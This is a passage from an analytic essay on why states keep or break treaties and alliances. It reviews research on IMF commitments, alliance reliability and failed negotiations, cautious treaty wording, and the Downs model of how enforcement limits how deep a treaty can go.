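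Signatories and non-signatories may also differ in ways that no dataset records, such as how strongly their governments believe in open markets. A government that believes in them is more likely to sign and less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein therefore adapted Heckman's correction, using one equation to predict which countries would sign and separate equations for the restrictions each group imposed. The estimated effect of the treaty shrank to about 13 points in some cases and close to nothing in others, and von Stein concluded that the legal promise had little effect of its own.

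Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. They agreed that most governments that sign intend to comply. But even a sincere government may be tempted to impose restrictions during a later run on its currency, and they argued that it will try harder to avoid them if it has signed. They also argued that a government that removes its restrictions to prepare for the treaty is already responding to it, so a researcher who ignores the years before signing will underestimate the treaty's effect.

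Simmons and Hopkins raise serious technical objections to von Stein's model. The signing equation included a variable marking the years after a country had signed. Because only countries that have signed have such years, the variable predicts signing almost perfectly, which makes a probit model's estimates unreliable. They found that the model gave 1,232 observations a probability of signing above 0.999999. They also saw no justification for the variables that von Stein assumed would affect signing but not restrictions. Justifying such variables is the weak point of Heckman's method in most applications.

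They then separated the correction for selection from the other changes that von Stein had made. For a country that last imposed restrictions one year earlier, the estimated effect of signing fell in stages:

| Model | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|
| Simmons's original approach | 26 points |
| The same, with a probit curve instead of a logit curve | 22 points |
| Von Stein's model with the correction for selection switched off | 16.4 points |
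| Von Stein's full model | 12.9 points |

Selection accounts for only 3.5 of the 13 points by which the estimates differ. Much of the rest comes from how each model accounted for the time since a country's last restriction, a choice on which reasonable statisticians differ. The last estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from −3.5 to 28.5 points. For countries that had gone two years or more without restrictions, the effect was about 2 points or less in every version of von Stein's model, so any effect the treaty has seems to be mainly on countries that have only recently stopped restricting payments.

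Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching, which compares signatories with non-signatories that have similar recorded characteristics. Their estimates were close to those of 2000. They also found a much smaller improvement before signing, with the share with restrictions falling from 70.5 to 65.9 percent. But matching can balance only recorded characteristics, and von Stein was mainly worried about unrecorded beliefs and intentions. If two countries look alike on paper and only one signs, there is probably a reason. Neither method settles how much of the effect is screening, and Simmons herself later called the available methods "highly imperfect".

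Both sides of the dispute accept that governments screen, but they disagree about whether the treaty does anything more. If it does, ordinary treaties are already a weak commitment technology, and some governments that could not otherwise have trusted one another have used them to form coalitions. A stronger technology would then add fewer coalitions. Someone other than the parties can also do the screening. The Fund's board mostly kept countries out until they had removed their restrictions, but most alliances have no such gatekeeper.

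### Allies with a bad record

If governments avoid partners they expect to default, states that break their promises should find it harder to get new allies. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* (Narang and LeVeck 2019) reviews several studies that suggest this happens. Gibler found that states that had honoured their commitments were more likely to find allies later. Crescenzi and colleagues found that past violations affect whether new alliances form, and modelled how the effect fades with time. These findings are the closest thing to direct evidence that governments screen their partners, but they come from comparing how often states found allies, not from observed refusals.

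Yet governments still form alliances with states that have broken earlier ones. Narang and LeVeck counted 71 violations of two-member alliances between 1919 and 1989, about 26 percent of the 272 alliances they considered. They counted states that declared an alliance over or broke off relations with their ally, as well as those that failed an ally in war. They then looked at how states with such records entered later offensive and defensive alliances, comparing two-member alliances with larger ones.

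For each past violation, a state that gained a new alliance was about 4 percent more likely to do so in a larger group than with a single partner. Narang and LeVeck explain this by comparing alliances to an investment portfolio. A state whose only ally has a 40 percent chance of staying at home has a 40 percent chance of fighting alone. If it has three such allies that decide independently, the chance that all of them stay at home is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 percent. If the same events would keep all three at home, the chance is still 40 percent, so a state does better to choose allies whose failures are unlikely to coincide. Narang and LeVeck found that violations were less closely correlated among members of larger alliances. They also found that less reliable members tended to be militarily stronger, perhaps because they had to offer more to be let in, and that states with unreliable partners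 signed more two-member pacts as a hedge.

A state's record of violations has a modest effect on the choice between a large alliance and a small one. Adding that record to the statistical model improved its fit by about one percentage point, and the measure does not distinguish states that kept every promise from states that never faced a test. The comparison also includes only states that gained an alliance, so it leaves out any that nobody would accept as an ally.

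Even so, the results suggest that governments do more than choose between signing and walking away. A government that doubts a partner can spread the risk across more partners, demand more soldiers or insist on tighter terms, and the alliance then appears in the record as one that formed. Some cooperation therefore survives mistrust, but in a clumsier and more expensive form. A commitment technology would still help in these cases, because the members could do without the extra partners and negotiations, but the gain would be smaller than in cases where mistrust had prevented an alliance altogether.

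### Promises that cost other governments little

Human rights treaties are the clearest case of governments making promises they do not intend to keep. Hafner-Burton and colleagues, citing Hathaway (2005) among others, observe that governments often join these treaties and then fail to honour them, because the institutions behind them are weak and other governments seldom retaliate. They give the example of Russia, which is bound by 11 of 18 global human rights treaties, many of them accepted in the Soviet period, and openly violates them.

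They also list examples from other fields. The European Union joined the World Trade Organization although its ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle probably broke the new rules, and Bangladesh promised to protect its workers in return for trade privileges that the United States later suspended. They also count the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which American negotiators signed without a politically workable plan for the cuts it required. But domestic politics kept the United States from ratifying Kyoto, so that promise was screened out before it became binding.

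Both rules explain why human rights treaties attract insincere promises. A government that mistreats its own citizens does little direct harm to the other signatories. Their loss from a breach, c, is therefore close to zero, so the rule p < b/(b + c) gives them no reason to reject even a partner that is almost certain to break its word. The promising government also loses little by breaking the treaty, so r is close to zero, while any approval it wins by signing comes immediately. Even a laborious ratification process then fails to separate sincere governments from insincere ones.

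In a defence pact between two states, a state that is attacked may lose territory or its independence if its ally does not fight. Each state therefore has strong reason to study its partner and refuse a pact it does not believe in. This caution should weaken in larger alliances, where each defector matters less, and when the prospective ally is a great power whose help is worth the risk. If mistrust has prevented many useful coalitions, they were most likely between pairs like Arden and Brell, which have a great deal to lose from a broken promise and no third partner to share the risk.

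## What do failed alliance negotiations reveal?

Failed talks may show whether mistrust or conflicting interests kept an alliance from forming, which a count of broken promises cannot. The political scientist Paul Poast gathered many cases of failed talks for *Arguing About Alliances* (2019), a book on why some alliance negotiations end in a treaty and others don't.

Failed talks are harder to find than treaties because they leave no signed document in an archive. Searching the papers of every foreign ministry would have taken too long, so Poast read published diplomatic histories, such as A. J. P. Taylor's *The Struggle for Mastery in Europe*, and recorded the negotiations that ended without a treaty. He combined these with the known alliance treaties of the same years to make a list of 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945 with at least one European participant. Of these, 181 ended in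 a treaty and 127, or 41 percent, did not.

The statistical analysis in Poast's book uses a narrower sample, limited to talks about offensive and defensive pacts with no more than five participants. Scott Wolford, in his review of the book, notes that half of the talks in this sample failed (Fuhrmann, Kim and colleagues 2021, *Roundtable XII-7*).

A failed negotiation doesn't always mean a lost alliance, because the same states could reach an agreement later or settle for something less than a promise to fight. Brett Ashley Leeds, another of the reviewers, asks whether talks that end in a promise to consult or to stay neutral should count as failures or successes.

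In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) argued that his evidence on failed talks explains why allies keep most of their promises. In a hypothetical set of 100 negotiations, 59 produce treaties, and allies would break a quarter of those promises if events tested them, as they did in Leeds's data for 1816 to 1944. If the other 41 negotiations had also produced treaties and allies had broken 60 percent of them, the violation rate for all 100 would have been 39 percent. If allies had broken all 41, it would have been 56 percent. Leaving out failed talks could therefore make allies look up to about 30 percentage points more reliable than all the states that negotiated.

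### Whom to fight, where and how

Poast argues that governments negotiating an alliance are mostly negotiating a joint war plan, which covers whom they will fight, where, and in general terms how. They often leave the detailed tactics to military planners. They will probably sign if their preferred plans match. Otherwise someone has to compromise, and the outcome depends on whether the participants have an attractive alternative, such as finding another ally, fighting alone, or leaving the threat to someone else.

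To test this, Poast measured how many rivals the participants shared and whether their military doctrines were compatible. If Arden and Brell both feared the strong neighbour, and each also had one rival of its own, they would share one rival out of three. He counted a state as having an alternative if it already had an ally. Talks were more likely to succeed when war plans were compatible. Having another ally made failure more likely, but only when the plans clashed.

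These measures are crude. Tongfi Kim, who also reviewed the book, points out that a government desperate for an ally will propose a plan close to whatever the other side wants. The two plans will then look compatible, although the sides really agreed because one needed the alliance too much to refuse.

Kim also checked the seven negotiations in the statistical sample that Poast's theory rated most likely to succeed, and doubts that the partners' interests were compatible in three of them. Saxony and Hanover signed a defence pact with Prussia in May 1849 and left it in October to side with Austria. Bulgaria signed pacts with Serbia in February 1912 and with Greece in May, and by June 1913 it was at war with both. The Balkan allies had agreed to fight the Ottoman Empire but fell out over the land they took from it. Agreeing on an enemy was enough for these states to sign treaties but did not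 make them reliable partners.

### Two failures: 1901 and 1939

Britain and Germany discussed an alliance on and off between 1898 and 1903, and Poast devotes a chapter to the talks of 1901. *The Anglo-German Alliance Talks and the Failure of Amateur Diplomacy* (Lajeunesse 2007) describes how Hermann von Eckardstein, a junior diplomat standing in for the sick German ambassador in London, misled both governments. On 18 March he proposed a defensive alliance to the British Foreign Secretary, Lord Lansdowne, under which each country would help the other if two hostile states attacked it. His superiors in Berlin had expressly forbidden him to raise the idea, so he reported that Lansdowne had raised it.

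Each government now believed that the other had asked for an alliance and must need it badly. Berlin therefore demanded more. By late March it wanted Britain to join the Triple Alliance, which bound Germany to Austria-Hungary and Italy, but Eckardstein hid this demand from Lansdowne until late May. British ministers did not want to fight for Austrian or Italian interests. They also thought that Germany was offering to defend only Britain itself, when Germany meant to include the whole British Empire.

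On 29 May the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, wrote that defending the German and Austrian frontiers against Russia would be a heavier burden than defending the British Isles against France. He also doubted that Britain's isolation had ever put it in danger. In November Lansdowne said that he would still consider a proposal that left out Austria and Italy, but no agreement followed.

Historians disagree about whether an alliance was ever possible. For decades most blamed Berlin for missing an opportunity, while later scholars concluded that the talks were doomed from the start. Lajeunesse blames the diplomats, and his evidence partly supports this, because their misreporting clearly made Berlin overestimate what Britain would concede. But the disagreement over Austria and Italy was real, and better diplomats would only have discovered it sooner.

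One test of why alliance talks failed is whether the deal would have been worth making if each side had been certain that the other would keep it. For Salisbury it would not have been, because he objected to the burden of Britain's own promise. By that test, the talks with Germany failed because of conflicting interests, at least on the terms Germany offered. The failure also fits Poast's theory, since Britain could stay out of Europe's alliances and work with Japan in Asia.

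There was also mistrust. When Joseph Chamberlain, the British Colonial Secretary, offered Germany an alliance in 1898, Friedrich von Holstein, a senior official at the German Foreign Office, suspected that Britain wanted Germany and its allies to do the fighting while it stayed out. This points to a commitment problem. Kaiser Wilhelm II objected for a different reason. He wanted Russia to expand in Asia so that it would be quieter in Europe. A binding British promise would have met Holstein's objection but not the Kaiser's.

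Salisbury himself doubted British promises. Years earlier, when Germany tried to draw Britain into the Triple Alliance, he had said that Parliament and the voters were too unpredictable for him to commit the country. This was partly an excuse, since his main objection was the risk of war with France or Russia. But he made a similar point in the 1901 memorandum, arguing that the public would repudiate a promise to fight for a cause it did not support. Because he doubted his own country's promises, a way to make them binding would probably have made him more reluctant to sign.

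Poast's book opens with a more famous failure, the talks between Britain, France and the Soviet Union in the summer of 1939 about an alliance against Germany. In August the Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany instead. Poast treats the failure as a dispute over war plans. Leeds suggests that the three may have disagreed less about how to fight than about when to fight and when to give way. The Soviet Union was willing to make a deal with Germany to divide Poland, and the western powers were not. Germany's offer also gave the Soviet Union the kind of alternative that, in Poast's theory, makes negotiations fail.

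On either reading, the main obstacle was that the parties wanted different things. But each side also had reason to fear that the other would leave it to face the German army alone, and a binding promise would have removed that fear. To know which obstacle mattered more, we would need to know whether Moscow would have preferred a guaranteed western alliance to half of Poland, and we cannot learn that from the failure of the talks.

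### What failed talks can show about trust

Poast's results seem to count against the argument that mistrust prevents many useful coalitions. If talks fail because governments want to fight different enemies in different places, a way to make their promises binding would not produce an agreement.

However, a clash of war plans can conceal a commitment problem. Suppose Arden's only enemy lies to the east and Brell's only enemy lies to the west. Help in a war raises the attacked state's payoff by 10 and lowers the helper's by 4. If each state is attacked once and both keep the pact, each ends up 6 better off. But once Brell has helped Arden, Arden is better off by 4 if it stays out of Brell's war. Brell can foresee this, so it won't agree to help Arden, and the talks fail. If the two had shared an enemy, each would have had its own reason to fight, and trust would have mattered less.

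This failure would appear in Poast's data as a case of incompatible threats, though a binding promise would have produced an alliance. Binding promises may also have prevented some of the other failures that look like conflicting interests, but finding out how many would require a close reading of the individual negotiations. Cases like 1901 fairly clearly don't belong in this group, because one side thought the exchange was a bad bargain even if both kept to it.

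Wolford raises a more general difficulty. If, before talks begin, governments rule out partners known to be unreliable, almost all the governments that negotiate will be reliable, and reliability will seem to have no effect on whether talks succeed.

Suppose 100 pairs of states would each gain from an alliance that both sides kept. In 50 of these pairs, one state is known to break its word, so they never open talks. The other 50 pairs negotiate, and 20 of them fail to agree on war plans. A researcher with complete minutes of all 50 negotiations would find that mistrust had ended none of them, even though it had prevented 50 alliances and disputes over war plans had prevented only 20.

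The same reasoning helps explain why war plans matter so much in Poast's data. Wolford notes that states must be unsure of each other's plans when talks begin, because otherwise those with incompatible plans would not meet. Governments learn about each other's war plans during the talks, so disagreements about them appear as failed negotiations. Poast's finding is good evidence about what ends negotiations, but it does not show that war plans prevent more alliances than mistrust does. The record should still include doubts that arise during the talks, as it does Holstein's suspicions, but it will not include doubts that everyone held beforehand.

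### Adding trade to the bargain

If some failed talks could have succeeded on better terms, then some viable alliances never formed. Poast looked for evidence of this in issue linkage, which means negotiating two or more separate matters as one deal. For example, a government might offer lower tariffs to a state hesitating over a defence pact.

Economic offers were rare. Poast found them in only 20 of the 308 negotiations, 12 involving trade and eight involving aid. They did not always work. In 1877 the British prime minister, Lord Beaconsfield, asked Austria-Hungary how much money it wanted in return for an alliance against Russia, but he did not get one.

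Poast estimated the effect of trade offers by matching negotiations on characteristics such as the size of the participants' armies, whether they shared borders and how many states took part. His doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, reports that an offer of trade raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points in negotiations between 1860 and 1945.

This estimate is probably too high, because a treaty records its trade clauses, whereas an offer made in failed talks survives only if a historian mentions it. Suppose historians know of ten trade offers, eight of which led to a treaty. The success rate looks like 80 percent, but if they have overlooked four failed offers, the true rate is 57 percent. When Poast allowed for missing offers, the largest effect consistent with his data and some mild assumptions was 23 percentage points.

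For 1815 to 1859, he found that trade offers reduced the chance of agreement by 51 points. He had not expected them to help in those years, since European governments did not yet see much value in freer trade, but a loss that large is hard to believe. The estimates for the two periods rest on a total of 12 trade offers. The later result is reasonable evidence that trade could help secure an alliance, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

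If the true effect were 23 points, adding a trade offer to 100 negotiations that lacked one would have produced about 23 more treaties. This assumes trade offers would have worked as well in those talks as in the ones that included them. But governments may have offered trade mainly where they already expected to succeed, and matching cannot fully correct for that.

Even if trade does bring about alliances, it may do so without solving a commitment problem. A concession can simply compensate a partner for accepting terms it dislikes, or for taking a risk. If the partner adds a trade concession worth t, which continues whatever happens, the earlier rule for joining, p < b/(b + c), becomes

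p < (b + t)/(b + c)

With b = 1 and c = 3, a concession worth 0.5 raises the cutoff from 25 to 37.5 percent. More alliances form, but the additional ones are with riskier partners. If trade provided only compensation, alliances with trade clauses should therefore break more often than others.

Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, studied buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are at war or recently were. These states are prone to invasion, so their allies have strong reasons to abandon them. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer opportunistic violations by their allies than buffer states in other alliances. They also avoided invasion and occupation more often, and third parties attacked them less.

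One explanation is that an ally with trade to lose has more reason to keep its promise, and that attackers know this. Governments would then always have had trade as a weak way to make their promises more credible. But a government might also grant trade privileges mainly to buffer states it already intended to defend, in which case a trade clause would be a sign of commitment rather than a cause of it.

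If linkage works, it is also puzzling that governments used it so seldom. Poast points to its drawbacks, such as opposition at home to trade concessions and the administrative work of complying with them. If problems of that size were enough to deter governments, many of the alliances they failed to form may not have been worth much to them. Alternatively, trade may have been too weak a tie to hold a partner whose survival was at stake, so only a much stronger guarantee would have made a difference.

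### Talks that never opened

Poast does not try to explain why governments start negotiating, and his data miss talks that historians overlooked. In his list of 308 negotiations, the five major European powers each reached agreement in 41 to 54 percent of their talks, while Serbia, Poland, Greece and Bulgaria had substantially higher rates. Major powers may have negotiated more often and more casually. But historians have also studied them more closely, so small states' failed talks may be more likely to be missing from the record.

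Talks that never opened far outnumber those that failed. Poast's 308 negotiations amount to fewer than three a year. Even 20 states make 190 possible pairs, so in most years very few pairs were negotiating an alliance. Most of the others probably had nothing to gain from one, but if Wolford is right, most of the alliances that mistrust prevented were between pairs that could have gained but never opened talks.

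Interviews and policy papers might reveal some of these cases, at least in the present. Kim considers how Vietnam or India would approach an alliance with the United States. He expects that they would fear eventual abandonment and worry about provoking China, so they would care more about whether Washington could credibly promise long-term protection than about the details of a war plan. This is speculation, and a binding American promise would not remove the risk of angering China. But the example fits the kind of alliance that the argument predicts is missing from the record, one that fails for lack of trust before anyone proposes a treaty.

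## How are agreements written so that they will be kept?

Governments that do sign a treaty can still protect themselves through its wording. The second step of the argument is that they write self-enforcing terms, often by promising less. A few words in an alliance treaty can determine whether a state has to go to war.

### Narrowing the promise

Negotiators can limit the events that trigger a promise, and they can limit what an ally must do once those events occur.

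The Triple Alliance, which Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy formed in 1882, limited its members' obligations mostly by restricting the events that triggered them. Under Article II, in the translation published by German History in Documents and Images, Germany and Austria-Hungary had to help Italy if France attacked it "without direct provocation on her part". Italy owed Germany the same help against France. Otherwise, Article III required help only if an ally suffered an unprovoked attack and was at war with at least two great powers outside the alliance. If Russia alone had attacked Austria-Hungary, Italy would not have had to fight.

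When Article II of the Triple Alliance applied, it required allies to help "with all their forces". Article I promised support more generally, but only "within the limits of their own interests", and a promise with that condition is almost impossible to break.

The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, NATO's founding document, has a broader trigger and a looser obligation. It names no enemy, but it applies only within a set region. Article 5 covers armed attacks "in Europe or North America", and the text that the United Nations (1949) registered also covered the Algerian departments of France, members' occupation forces in Europe and islands in the North Atlantic. The treaty did not oblige members to help if another member's colony in Asia was attacked.

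Within that region, each ally must assist the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force", according to the official text on NATO's website. An ally that sent supplies but no soldiers could fairly claim to have kept its word. The allies also vote on whether an armed attack has taken place, according to *NATO's Response to Aggression*, a commentary from the think tank CEPA. Under Article 4, which covers threats short of an attack, members promise only to consult.

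Some agreements commit the parties only to consult each other. In 1912 Britain and France put in writing that neither was committed to fight for the other. Their military staffs would keep planning for a joint war, and if war threatened, the governments would discuss whether to fight together. Britain fought in 1914, though it could have stayed out without breaking this agreement.

### Italy in 1914

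In the summer of 1914, Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, and Germany declared war on Russia and then on France. Italy had a formal alliance with Austria-Hungary and Germany, the Triple Alliance, but declared itself neutral. According to the military historian Haskew, its government reasoned that the alliance was defensive and that its partners had started the war.

The 1980 studies count an ally as having failed its partner if it does not join the war, so Italy was unreliable under their rule. But Italy did not break the treaty, because nobody had attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary first. *1882 The Triple Alliance*, a short reference history, also describes a clause under which the partners owed only benevolent neutrality to a member that was forced to make war on another power.

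Italy had taken care to keep its freedom to stay neutral. In November 1902 it reached an understanding with France that each would stay neutral if the other came under attack. This was compatible with the Triple Alliance only because the alliance did not cover wars that Germany started. The meaning of "direct" in the phrase "direct provocation" mattered so much that the French ambassador and the Italian foreign minister exchanged further letters the next day to define it.

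Italy's conduct in 1915 is harder to defend. The partners had last renewed the Triple Alliance in December 1912, for six years from July 1914. Italy renounced it in May 1915 and declared war on Austria-Hungary less than three weeks later.

The case clearly shows how a narrow term can make staying out of a war count as compliance. It is weaker evidence that mistrust kept the partners from forming a deeper alliance. Germany and Austria-Hungary would have liked Italy to promise to fight in any war, but Italy did not want to help Austria-Hungary, an old enemy whose territory it wanted, win a war in the Balkans. Even a guarantee that its partners would keep their promises would probably not have changed that. The narrow wording seems mostly to reflect conflicting interests.

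### Who writes careful promises

Alliance treaties often limit what their members promise. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, who also produced the newest estimates of reliability, examined 536 alliances formed between 1815 and 2003 in *Careful Commitments* (2015), leaving out pure nonaggression pacts. In 171 of them, or 32 percent, the members promised only to consult. Another 260 promised defence, but 116 of these restricted the promise to a particular enemy, a particular place or an unprovoked attack. The other 144, about 27 percent of all 536, promised defence without such limits.

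Partial promises are puzzling if the purpose of an alliance is to deter attackers, because attackers can infer that the ally may not come. Some scholars think governments accept weaker deterrence to restrain their partners, since an ally sure of support may pick fights. Chiba and colleagues reply that a state can always refuse to join a war that its partner provoked. It gets dragged in only if breaking the promise would hurt it more than fighting, so the leaders with the most to lose from a breach should be the most careful about what they sign.

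They expected to find such leaders in democracies, where voters who care about the country's reputation can easily remove a leader who has damaged it. The data support this. With other recorded differences held at their average, an alliance had a 20 percent chance of promising only consultation if none of its members were democracies, 35 percent if half were, and 55 percent if all were. Democracies that signed defence pacts were also more likely to limit them, with the odds of a limit about 2.7 times as high in all-democratic pacts as in pacts without democracies. This estimate is less certain because few defence pacts have had only democratic members, and the evidence is weaker when pacts are compared only by whether they include any democracy.

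The alternative explanation that democracies faced fewer dangers is weak, because the analysis controlled for the level of threat, ongoing wars and how similar the members' interests were. But the analysis covers only terms that every member accepted, so these data, too, omit any democracy that demanded a limit and left the negotiations when its partner refused.

The results also help explain why Leeds found that democracies were more reliable allies while Gartzke and Gleditsch found the opposite. Democracies limit their treaty obligations more often, so a count that ignores treaty terms, as Gartzke and Gleditsch's mainly did, will show more absences for them even if they keep every promise.

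This evidence supports step 2 of the argument well, but it is a problem for step 4, which predicts many new coalitions once promises become binding. Elected leaders already find promises more binding than other leaders do, and they promise less. They doubt whether they themselves will keep their promises, and making those promises more binding would not ease that doubt.

Under the rule for signing, q < (s − k)/r, binding promises would help such leaders only if s, the gain from signing, rose enough to offset the increase in r, the cost of a breach. In the earlier example, with s = 3, k = 1 and r = 10, the limit on q, the chance of breaking the promise, was 20 percent. If a commitment technology doubles r, the limit falls to 10 percent unless s also rises. The gain may well rise, because a partner will offer more for a promise it can rely on, but s would have to reach 5 to restore the old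 limit.

Mattes (2012), in *Reputation, Symmetry, and Alliance Design*, argues that when prospective members have broken alliances before, the signatories will accept burdensome terms to make the new one more reliable. They define more precisely when the obligations apply, link the alliance to other matters such as trade, or set up joint institutions. She expects this mainly in symmetric alliances, whose members have similar strength and need one another's support. In an asymmetric alliance, the stronger member can often manage without its partner's army and has less reason to accept such terms, while the weaker one may be too dependent to demand them. If so, the wording of a treaty between a great power and a small state is weak evidence of how far they trusted each other.

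A precise clause is therefore ambiguous evidence, because it can narrow a promise, as in 1882, but can also make a breach easier to prove. Leppo's doctoral dissertation, *Crafting Commitment*, treats precision and military integration as jointly determining how deep an alliance is. This seems a better guide than wording alone, because NATO's Article 5 lets each ally choose its response, yet the joint commands and the American troops stationed in Europe would make it very hard to stand aside.

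### The limits on a tariff treaty

The depth of an agreement is easier to measure when the agreement is about quantities, such as tariffs or emissions. Downs and colleagues would ideally measure depth as the share of the benefits of perfect cooperation in a field that a treaty captures. Since nobody can observe perfect cooperation, they instead measure how far the treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

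That still requires a guess about what states would have done without the agreement, based either on their conduct when they signed or on the trend beforehand. If a country has been cutting its tariffs by 2 points a year and signs a treaty to cut them by 10 points over five years, the treaty is 10 points deep by the first method and has no depth by the second.

Their model has two states, each of which would charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement. Both would gain from cutting tariffs together, but each would gain more by restoring its own tariff while the other kept its cut. If one cheats, the treaty lapses for a fixed number of periods and both tariffs go back up. The discount factor is 0.95, so a benefit in the next period is worth 95 percent as much as the same benefit now, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 percent.

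For a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent, the threat of two periods of higher tariffs is enough to deter cheating. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even if the punishment never ends, the states can sustain a cut of at most 37.19 percent.

As tariff cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Each state starts at the tariff that suits it best, so it loses almost nothing from a small cut of its own, but it gains from even the first point of its partner's cut. Small mutual cuts are therefore nearly all gain. With deeper cuts, the state loses more from each further point, and by cheating it recovers the whole loss at once while still benefiting from its partner's low tariff. With the payoffs that Downs and colleagues use, the gain from cheating on equal cuts grows with the square of the cut.

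A simplified version with invented payoffs shows what follows from this. Let a mutual cut of x points be worth 2x to each state in every period, and let a single period of cheating bring an extra x². A punishment of n periods deters cheating if

x² ≤ 2x(0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ)

The left side is what the cheater gains now, and the right side is what it loses later. If the punishment never ends, the sum in brackets is 19, so x can be at most 38.

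| Mutual cut | Benefit to each state per period | Extra gain from cheating once | Periods of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10 | 25 | 3 |
| 10 points | 20 | 100 | 6 |
| 20 points | 40 | 400 | 15 |
| 30 points | 60 | 900 | 31 |
| 38 points | 76 | 1,444 | endless |
| 50 points | 100 | 2,500 | no length is enough |

Doubling a tariff cut doubles the benefit but quadruples the temptation to cheat. States that understood this would sign only treaties they could enforce, and they would keep them. A historian would find a violation rate of zero whether the states had cut their tariffs by 5 points or by 38. The 50-point treaty would have been the best of the six for both sides, but she would never see it because they would not have signed it.

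In practice the limit is probably lower, because threats of long punishment are hard to believe. Higher tariffs also hurt the state that imposes them, so after a few periods both states would rather forgive and start again. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, adds that states can mistake innocent conduct for cheating. A harsh rule would then punish a state that had not cheated and could set off a spiral of retaliation, so governments have reason to demand strong evidence first.

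However, states can also punish cheating in ways other than retaliating in kind, such as a fine, a domestic court ruling or the loss of a benefit in some other field. The punishment only has to offset what the cheat gained. These penalties can support deeper treaties than the model allows.

Defence pacts are harder to enforce than tariff treaties. If Brell promises to defend Arden but stays out of the war and Arden falls, Arden cannot punish Brell by withholding help later. The temptation to break the promise is also greatest when the ally most needs help. States therefore have a strong reason to promise help only where they would want to give it anyway.

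### The managerial school

Downs and colleagues gave the name "managerial school" to the scholars who had concluded from high compliance that enforcement matters little. The best known were the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. They argued that when states fall short, it is usually because treaty language is ambiguous, a government lacks the money or officials to do what it promised, or social or economic conditions change faster than expected, rather than because of deliberate defiance.

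The remedy is then to help the state comply, by settling disputes over what the agreement means, providing money and expertise, and making conduct more transparent so that others can see who is falling behind. In this view, punishment does little good. Sanctions look illegitimate because only powerful states can impose them. Retaliation in kind also harms the states that complied, as when a country answers illegal pollution with more pollution.

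A commitment technology does not help a government that wants to comply but cannot. If the managerial school is right that most violations are of this kind, binding promises would bring little new cooperation, which would weaken the argument about lost coalitions.

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high and enforcement rare, but they dispute what would happen if states tried to cooperate more deeply. If enforcement is irrelevant, many treaties should require large changes without any means of punishment, whereas if the tariff model is roughly right, unenforced treaties should mostly require only small changes.

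### How much treaties required

The American arms control agreements signed after 1945 mostly fit the tariff model. Some, like the agreement to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, gave neither side a reason to cheat. The interim agreement of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in 1972, froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers at roughly its existing level and let both sides add submarine-launched missiles. Its successor, SALT II, required cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the number of land-based missiles with several warheads to rise by 40 percent between its signing and 1985. With the cruise missiles it permitted, the total number of nuclear weapons could grow by 50 to 70 percent.

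Later agreements went much further. The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces eliminated a class of missiles, another treaty sharply cut conventional forces in Europe, and START reduced the strategic launchers and bombers it covered by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent. None provided for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that deep agreements without enforcement "clearly do" exist, though they doubt that these were as deep as they look. The cuts were large compared with what the Soviet Union had been doing, but its political system was collapsing and it might have made many of them anyway.

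This defence works better for START, signed in 1991, than for the intermediate-range treaty, signed in 1987, when few people expected the Soviet Union to disappear. Gorbachev's reforms were already under way in 1987, so it is uncertain what would have happened without the treaty. But explaining away every deep agreement by saying that the parties must have wanted the cuts is risky, because almost any successful treaty would then count as shallow.

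The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that damage the ozone layer, raises the same problem. Most of the cuts in emissions came before states ratified it, though the size of the cuts makes it look like a deep agreement. Downs and colleagues cite Murdoch and Sandler's conclusion that the protocol "codified reductions in CFC emissions that polluters were voluntarily prepared to accomplish". In his later article, Downs adds that the big American producers had quickly developed substitutes, which gave firms such as DuPont a reason to lobby for the treaty.

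However, the protocol may have caused some of the early cuts that make it look unnecessary, because firms that expect a ban may start replacing a product before the ban takes effect. Simmons and Hopkins made a similar argument about the IMF's Article VIII.

Downs and his co-workers ran a broader test on 50 multilateral environmental agreements that were in force and that the United States had signed. Of these, 35 had no enforcement provisions or only nonbinding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten specified sanctions, fines or enforcement in domestic law. They also scored each agreement for enforcement and depth, and found that deeper agreements tended to have stronger enforcement, with a correlation of 0.74.

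This is a strong relationship, and it fits the model, in which states that want a deeper treaty have to accept stronger enforcement. But Downs calls the depth measure "admittedly crude", and it records how much conduct changed after an agreement, whereas the model is about how much change the agreement required. Suppose two treaties demand the same cut and only one is enforced. If enforcement works, conduct changes more under the enforced treaty, which then gets a higher depth score although both were equally ambitious. The correlation would then show that enforcement makes states comply, which also counts against the managerial school's view, but not that a lack of enforcement leads them to write shallow treaties. The sample also excludes agreements that states abandoned because they could not agree on enforcement.

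Downs also compared two ways of building an agreement. Fourteen of the 50 agreements began with as many members as possible and soft obligations, in the hope that members would gradually want to do more. Seven began with fewer states and much stronger enforcement, and admitted others later. The typical agreement in the first group changed conduct significantly less, and nearly a third of that group seemed to have achieved nothing. Membership in the seven with stronger enforcement grew by an average of 308 percent. Seven is a small sample, and states may choose this method mainly for problems where even a few of them can gain a lot. Still, the result suggests that strong enforcement does not necessarily drive members away.

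### Why states break ambitious treaties

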